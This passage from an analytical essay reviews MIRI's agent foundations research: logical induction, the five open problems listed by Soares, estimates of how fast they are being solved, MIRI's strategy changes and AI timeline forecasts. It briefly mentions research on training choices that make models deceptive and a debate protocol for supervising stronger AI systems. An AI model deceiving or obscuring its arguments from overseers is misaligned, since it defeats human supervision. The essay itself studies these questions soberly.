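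There is also good news for people who hope to use idealized theory. If returns run from 0 to 1, the error in the agent's estimate of how well a plan will do is at most

δ + √((ln 2)cη/2),

where δ is the chance of entering a situation that the plan makes more than *c* times as common as it was in training. With η = 0.001, *c* = 10 and δ = 2%, the estimate is off by at most about 0.08. This holds for any type of predictor and for a finite task, so it is the kind of guarantee that logical induction lacks.

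It is difficult to show that a real model meets the conditions. According to Suwandi, neither a low loss on the training data nor good prediction of unrelated text is enough to establish a small η, and results such as Bloem's give a reason to make the assumption but do not prove it. Dewey was therefore partly right, since an approximation can lose the ideal's guarantees in the very cases a planner will seek out, but researchers can now state which conditions would preserve some of them.

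### Theory that starts from the learning system

Other theorists begin with the systems that companies train. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds such work through its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* lists problems about how training shapes a network. One is to find a few measurable quantities that predict where a training run will end up. Another is to find out which training choices make a model more likely to be helpful or deceptive. A third is to bound how fast a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further.

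AISI also asks for guarantees for agents that can run on the largest current hardware, so that proofs apply to real systems instead of "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". It still sees a use for idealized theory, and asks for a computable way of preferring simple hypotheses that would let an agent plan optimally in a reasonable amount of time. It cites later work by Kosoy as a possible starting point. The list also includes consistency training, which teaches a model to give answers that fit together, as a promising substitute for expensive human ratings.

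Starting from real systems makes it easier to tell whether a theory is relevant, because anyone can compare its predictions with the next training run, but it doesn't make the theory easy to find. AISI itself says that researchers still lack a concise theory that predicts how training will go, and most of the entries are open questions. The slow progress of idealized theory towards practice is therefore only partly a sign that MIRI chose the wrong starting point.

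### What would count as crossing over

By the end of 2026, Solomonoff induction had helped shape a small experiment on real text, and bets had become a useful test of language models. But there is still no clear case of anyone using logical induction to build, repair or predict the behaviour of a working AI system. The lack of such a case makes Dewey's objection stronger than it was in 2017.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave a good example of what success would look like, a 2013 method by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling for training neural networks to approximate Bayesian inference. The method can't compute the probability that the ideal calculation would give to the data, so it maximizes a lower bound on that probability. Its users therefore know which ideal they are approximating and that any error is an underestimate. An equivalent for logical induction would be an upper bound, which a developer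 could measure, on how much an efficient bettor could still win by betting against a real model.

The experiment proposed in 2016 would be a more modest start. Someone could train a model to forecast the outputs of short programs, let fast traders bet against it, and test it on logical patterns that none of those traders had looked for. ArbitrageForecaster failed that sort of test. If a model trained this way passed it, and did better than an ordinary model given the same computing time, the practical rebuttal would be much weaker.

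For alignment, the result would also have to bear on safety. *ARCHES* says that a working theory of bounded reasoning would remove the need to run any experiment whose outcome it already predicts, which suggests a suitable standard. Such a theory would provide the kind of help MIRI set out to give if a developer could use it to work out that a planned system would misjudge its own future behaviour, and could then change the design before training the system.

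## Whether other problems followed, and whether the pace is enough

The delay in putting logical induction to use would matter less if theorists had kept solving problems at the pace of 2016. Soares's list makes it easy to check whether they kept that pace, because he named all five problems before anyone knew which would be solved.

### The five problems in December 2026

Logical induction is still the best general answer to the problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty. Soares, later theorists, and the expert who reviewed it for Open Philanthropy in 2017 all consider it a major advance, though Garrabrant and colleagues call it partial. Sam Eisenstat found a notable addition, which Demski described in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018). With some earlier methods, someone choosing which theorems to show a reasoner could push its confidence in an undecided claim up and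 down forever. Eisenstat's method prevents this by keeping every unrefuted claim above a fixed minimum probability. Theorists still have no good guarantees for a fixed amount of computing and no way to choose which questions are worth thinking about.

The best-known later work on decisions is *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which Yudkowsky and Soares advise an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, since the copy will do the same. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, thought the theory gives bad advice in other cases. For example, a blackmail victim who follows it may have to refuse to pay and be ruined, on the grounds that people who would refuse receive fewer threats. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no general way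 to work out what would follow if a procedure gave an output other than the one it gives. Finding one was the hard part of the problem in 2015, and no one has done it yet.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is the most developed proposal for how an agent can learn about a world from inside it. An ordinary Bayesian needs a hypothesis that describes the whole world correctly, and an agent smaller than its world can't hold one. Kosoy and Appel allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world, such as "every second bit is 0". The agent treats such a hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions that fit it, and picks the plan whose expected result is best under the worst distribution in the set. The UK AI Security Institute cites Kosoy's later work only as a possible starting point. But a participant in the 2025 discussion of *The Failed Strategy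 of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* considered one part of the problem largely solved, namely how minds too small to run Solomonoff induction can still extrapolate from old data to new. Nobody has combined these pieces into an accepted theory of an agent that learns about a world containing itself.

John Wentworth and David Lorell developed a promising concept, the natural latent, for the problem of what goals refer to. Temperature is an example. You can measure it from either half of a box of gas, and once you know it, examining one half gives you almost no more information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if a second model of the gas makes the same predictions, and its hidden quantities explain the link between the two halves, you can work out the temperature from those quantities. This is real progress towards goals that keep their meaning when the agent's picture of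 physics changes. But a new theory of physics usually makes some different predictions, and nobody has shown that the things people care about behave like temperature.

The best result on reasoning about smarter reasoners is still the self-trust theorem in *Logical Induction*, which covers a reasoner's trust in the later beliefs of the same algorithm. A designer would also want grounds to trust a successor that has a different design and takes actions. Some progress has come from outside agent foundations. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras studied two AI systems that argue in front of a weaker judge. They proved that the honest one can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent, provided its argument does not depend on tiny differences in probability. This theorem is about supervising a stronger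 system and doesn't cover when an agent should build one.

By a strict count, one of the five problems has an idealized solution. The theorem that solved it also partly answers a second, and the other three have new concepts but no solution that specialists generally accept. Two years after the breakthrough, Demski and Garrabrant's overview, *Embedded Agency* (2018), still presented most of these problems as sources of confusion.

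### Quick results that were not on the list

Counting only five problems could be unfair to MIRI, because its researchers also solved problems that Soares did not list. Two of those solutions are well known, and both came quickly.

One problem is cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so changing a single character would end the cooperation. At a MIRI workshop in 2013, researchers studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will, and published the results the next year in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

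It looks as though two such programs would wait for each other forever. Löb's theorem shows why they don't. It states that if you can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", then φ itself has a proof. Let φ be "both programs cooperate":

1. Suppose φ has a proof. Each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and φ will be true.
2. Step 1 is itself a proof of "if φ has a proof, then φ is true".
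3. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The other quick result is the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability above 50%?", even about programs that consult the device. A program could query the device about itself and then do the opposite of what the device predicts. The device avoids contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly 50%. The program then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no, each half the time, so its probability of outputting 1 is indeed 50%. As with prices in logical induction, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

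This device solved the grain of truth problem, one of Soares's examples from game theory, which had been open since 1993. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved that players who learn about each other end up close to an equilibrium if each gives some probability in advance to what the others will really do. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a large class of strategies that meets this condition and includes every strategy a computer can carry out. The solution came about a year after Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano published reflective oracles.

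So between 2013 and 2016, a very small group produced three results that each replaced an apparent paradox with a theorem. This is better evidence of skill than logical induction alone, but it makes the following decade look worse. The strongest candidate for a fourth result of this kind is *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), in which Garrabrant showed how to infer which of two things came first from probabilities alone. Take two yes-or-no facts, X and Y, with these probabilities:

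| | Y is true | Y is false |
|---|---|---|
| **X is true** | 9% | 81% |
| **X is false** | 9% | 1% |

X is true 90% of the time, and X and Y match 10% of the time. The chance of a match is 10% whether X is true (9 in 90) or false (1 in 10), so matching is independent of X. But if Y is true, the chance of a match rises to 50% (9 in 18). The natural explanation is that X came first and something unrelated to X then decided whether Y would match it. You cannot determine this direction with Pearl's causal networks from X and Y alone, because an arrow either way fits the same probabilities.

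Garrabrant was therefore competing directly with the work Shulman had used as his standard in 2013. Garrabrant's theory is elegant, and theorists have continued to develop it. But it has had far less effect on the rest of AI than Pearl's networks, and it is hard to compare with the earlier three because it didn't answer a question others had been asking.

### A rough estimate of the pace

A simple model can show how much this record reveals about the other problems. Suppose each problem has the same constant rate *r* of being solved per year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* problems all stay open for *t* years is then e^(−*nrt*). Consider three possible rates:

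- **Fast:** 0.2 a year, so a problem takes 5 years on average.
- **Medium:** 0.05 a year, or 20 years on average.
- **Slow:** 0.02 a year, or 50 years on average.

The paper came fifteen months after Soares set out his five-year hopes. The chance of solving at least one of five problems in that time is 71% at the fast rate, 27% at the medium rate and 12% at the slow rate. Anyone judging from this one solution alone in September 2016 would have had a reason to lean towards "fast".

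In the ten years since, none of the other four problems has been solved. The chance of that is about 0.03% at the fast rate, 14% at the medium rate and 45% at the slow rate. Multiplying each of these by the earlier figure for the same rate gives about 0.02%, 3.6% and 5.3%. Someone who initially gave the three rates equal probability would now give "fast" about 0.3%, "medium" 41% and "slow" 59%. The record therefore nearly rules out the fast rate, but it barely distinguishes the medium rate (an average of 20 years) from the slow rate (an average of 50).

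The starting date makes little difference. Counting from June 2013, when Garrabrant first thought about the problem, raises "slow" only from 59% to 62%.

The number of successes matters far more. Soares counted serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of the problems, and a generous reader could treat these as solved. The table repeats the calculation for at least one, at least two and at least three solutions in the first fifteen months, followed by none in the next ten years.

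| Problems counted as solved by September 2016 | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3% | 41% | 59% |
| Two | 7% | 65% | 28% |
| Three | 62% | 34% | 4% |

With three successes, "fast" is the most likely hypothesis even after a decade without another. But that row would be right only if three separate solutions had happened to arrive together, and a single idea produced all the progress. It also counts problems as solved when Soares claimed only serious progress on them. The first row is the most reasonable, and the second is about as optimistic as one can fairly be.

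A longer list gives a similar answer. Adding cooperation between programs and the grain of truth problem to the original five makes seven problems, counted from January 2013. Three were solved, one after about a year and two after about three and a half years, while the other four have been open for nearly fourteen. That makes three solutions in about 64 problem-years, or 0.05 a year, which is the medium rate. However, anyone who adds successes that the original list left out should add the failures too. Including three other problems that MIRI recognized in those years (making a machine indifferent to its off switch, limiting its side effects, and teaching it human values) lowers the rate to about 0.03.

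### Counting work instead of years

Calendar time is a poor measure of difficulty if few people were working, because even an easy problem stays open when nobody works on it. Suppose instead that each problem takes an average of 8 researcher-years (roughly what logical induction took), 30 or 100.

The amount of work on the five problems is a guess. Suppose researchers had put in 12 researcher-years by September 2016, about 8 of them on logical uncertainty, and the equivalent of six people then worked full time on the other four problems for ten years, adding 60 more. If the three averages again start out equally probable, an average of 8 researcher-years per problem ends up with a probability of 0.4%, 30 with 42% and 100 with 58%. These probabilities are almost identical to those for calendar years.

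If the later effort was only 20 researcher-years, or two full-time people over the decade, the figures become 20%, 52% and 28%. It is then quite possible that the remaining problems are no harder than logical uncertainty and that hardly anyone has tried to solve them. Twenty is probably too low, since MIRI kept a small agent foundations team for most of the decade and theorists elsewhere, including Kosoy and Wentworth, worked on the same questions. But much of that work explored related ideas, such as finite factored sets, so the effort spent directly on the listed problems could be well below 60 researcher-years.

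Both versions also assume that the rate stays constant. If MIRI solved its easiest problems first, as Soares's remark about low-hanging fruit suggests, the rate for the remaining problems was lower from the start, and the early success is even weaker evidence of how quickly they can be solved.

### MIRI changes course three times

MIRI's own decisions are another kind of evidence, because its leaders knew the research better than any outside forecaster. The institute focused on agent foundations from 2013, but between 2017 and 2020 its main effort went into new research directions that involved much more engineering.

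Soares explained the change in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He wanted to find new foundations for machine learning, as an alternative to gradient descent, that would make systems transparent and easier to align from the start. He described the purpose of all MIRI's research as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. The change suggests that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought agent foundations was the best use of most new staff, but that work continued alongside the new research, so the change was not an admission that the older problems had proved intractable.

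MIRI also decided to keep most of the new work private by default, so a lack of published results between 2018 and 2020 is not good evidence that it produced nothing. This caveat doesn't apply to the five problems, because MIRI's researchers kept publishing on them.

The second change came at the end of 2020, when MIRI reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the new directions had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI (2024) later wrote that it had scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021.

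In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone asked why a donor should choose MIRI over other organisations, and a MIRI employee, Duncan Sabien, replied with an account of these years. He called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. He thought a research push in 2020 and 2021, an ambitious project that put many people to work on a speculative idea, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Sabien was giving a personal opinion during a fundraiser, which is a reason to discount his praise, but his admission of failure is more credible because it did not help the appeal.

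His account also separates agent foundations from the project that failed outright, though critics sometimes combine the two. He claims that the older research influenced how people think, which could be true even if most of its problems are still open.

The third change was the largest. In 2023 MIRI began to move into public communication and governance, and it announced the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute changed its strategy because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

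In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of the new strategy. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The decision process and then the search for grants and jobs had taken much of his research time that year. Garrabrant and the rest of the team also left at the end of June to continue as independent researchers.

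### Difficulty, time or people

MIRI explained in June 2024 that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored its agent foundations team, had grown pessimistic about such work producing significant results within the relevant timeframe, because AI capabilities had advanced so quickly. That judgment depends on both how long the research will take and how much time is left, since a thirty-year project that would be reasonable with fifty years left would be hopeless with five.

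The sequence of events suggests that MIRI closed the team mainly for lack of time. The closure came about fifteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and MIRI's leaders had praised the team's results. If they had closed it because they thought the problems were intractable, they could have reached that conclusion around 2020, when four years had passed without a second result like logical induction. But a shorter deadline can't be the whole explanation, because at the fast rate about 86% of the problems would have been solved within ten years, and MIRI would have had good reason to keep going.

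Open Philanthropy had granted MIRI $7.7 million in 2020, so a shortage of money does not explain the closure either. A shortage of suitable people might explain the slow progress before it. Three participants in the 2025 discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* disagreed about this, each emphasizing a different explanation.

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, saw real progress in decision theory, logical induction and *Embedded Agency*, but did not think the best work of about ten years was on track to be a clear 10% of what was needed. At that rate, the whole task would take more than a century. Pace doubted that progress is linear, and he was more worried that there were too few new results for a new set of concepts to emerge, even given ten times as long. If he could build the field himself over a hundred years, he would give it perhaps a 25% chance of success.

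He had also watched the number of people working on "alignment" grow about a hundredfold, and thought most of them had avoided the central problems. He called this "street-lighting", a term he borrowed from Wentworth, after the man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. If he is right, adding people will not help much unless what they work on also changes.

A second participant drew the opposite conclusion from the same ten years. They listed several insights that might be early steps towards a science of intelligence, including natural latents and a better understanding of what neural networks learn. They would feel very good about this progress in a normal scientific field with no deadline, especially one this small, but wrote that the lack of time is what "really kills it". They guessed that all spending on technical alignment work and AI governance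 over twenty years came to less than the annual cost of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which is about €1.2 billion.

Pace and the second participant disagree partly about what to count. Pace named mostly work in the tradition of MIRI's agenda, while the second participant included discoveries about neural networks, many of which came from machine learning. Both assessments could therefore be right, with agent foundations in the narrow sense having moved slowly and the wider study of minds and learning having moved faster.

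A third participant thought people had hardly tried. In their view, fast progress on deep technical problems usually comes from a genius of the kind that appears a few times in a generation, a large group of researchers, or both. They admired Garrabrant but thought even he was not that kind of genius, and said he had agreed. For a fair test, they suggested a dozen people of his calibre at each of a dozen universities, 144 in all. Such a group would do 60 researcher-years of work in five months.

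Others doubted that more researchers would be enough. One participant thought understanding minds might be harder than anything humanity has done and could take many hundreds of geniuses. The third participant granted that the problem might be unsolvable in practice, and compared it to Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive all of mathematics from logic. The participant wrote that if the whole world had joined in, people might have reached Gödel's theorems sooner but would probably have wasted more time.

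That comparison is useful, though from MIRI's point of view, reaching Gödel's result sooner would not have been a waste. Sawin and Demski's theorem helped to solve logical uncertainty by showing which requirements were impossible to meet. A larger effort on the remaining problems would probably produce either solutions or similar impossibility proofs, and either would be better evidence about tractability than another decade of work by a handful of people.

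The estimates above don't show whether Pace or the third participant is right. If the remaining problems received about 60 researcher-years, they are probably harder than logical uncertainty was, but if they received 20, the main difference may be that they were neglected. Nobody has measured the effort closely enough to tell, and the change in MIRI's priorities has made it harder to measure because its former researchers now depend on separate grants.

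### How much time is left

Whether any of these rates is fast enough depends on when advanced AI arrives. Forecasts are now generally earlier than Soares's 2015 range of 5 to 80 years, but they still differ by decades.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is near the early end. He provisionally puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). By "Minimal AGI" he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is a lower standard than outperforming experts. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert.

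The latest of these dates comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May. The panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, in 2047. Part of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's comes from their different milestones. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

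The same simple model gives the chance that all four remaining problems have idealized solutions by a given date:

| Rate | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1% | 97% |
| Medium | less than 0.001% | 24% |
| Slow | less than 0.001% | 2% |

Weighting the rates by the probabilities for one success gives about an 11% chance that the theory will be complete by the end of 2050. If Legg is right, the theory will not be complete before the first systems of the kind he describes at any of the three rates, but if the panel is right, it has a small but real chance. These estimates cover only idealized solutions, which take further time to apply.

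A complete theory may not be necessary, and even one more solution would be worth having. The chance of at least one more by the end of 2027 is 55% at the fast rate, 18% at the medium rate and 8% at the slow rate, or about 12% with the same weights. Pace's estimate of 25% for a whole century is lower than the model's, which is 56% for solving four problems in a hundred years even at the slow rate. But he was judging the technical problems of alignment as a whole, including any that nobody has stated yet.

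The assumption most likely to fail is that future work will proceed at the same pace as past work. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, and people may be able to use them to do in months what took Garrabrant's group years. Suppose AI raises the medium rate tenfold, to 0.5 a year, starting now. The chance of solving all four problems would then be about 2% by the end of 2027, 36% by the end of 2029 and 88% by the end of 2033. If Erdil's median is right, that would be early enough.

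A tenfold increase is a generous assumption, because three of the four problems still lack the precise statement a proof system needs. The same systems are also speeding up AI research more broadly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Such tools give agent foundations more time only if they speed up the theory more than they speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe.
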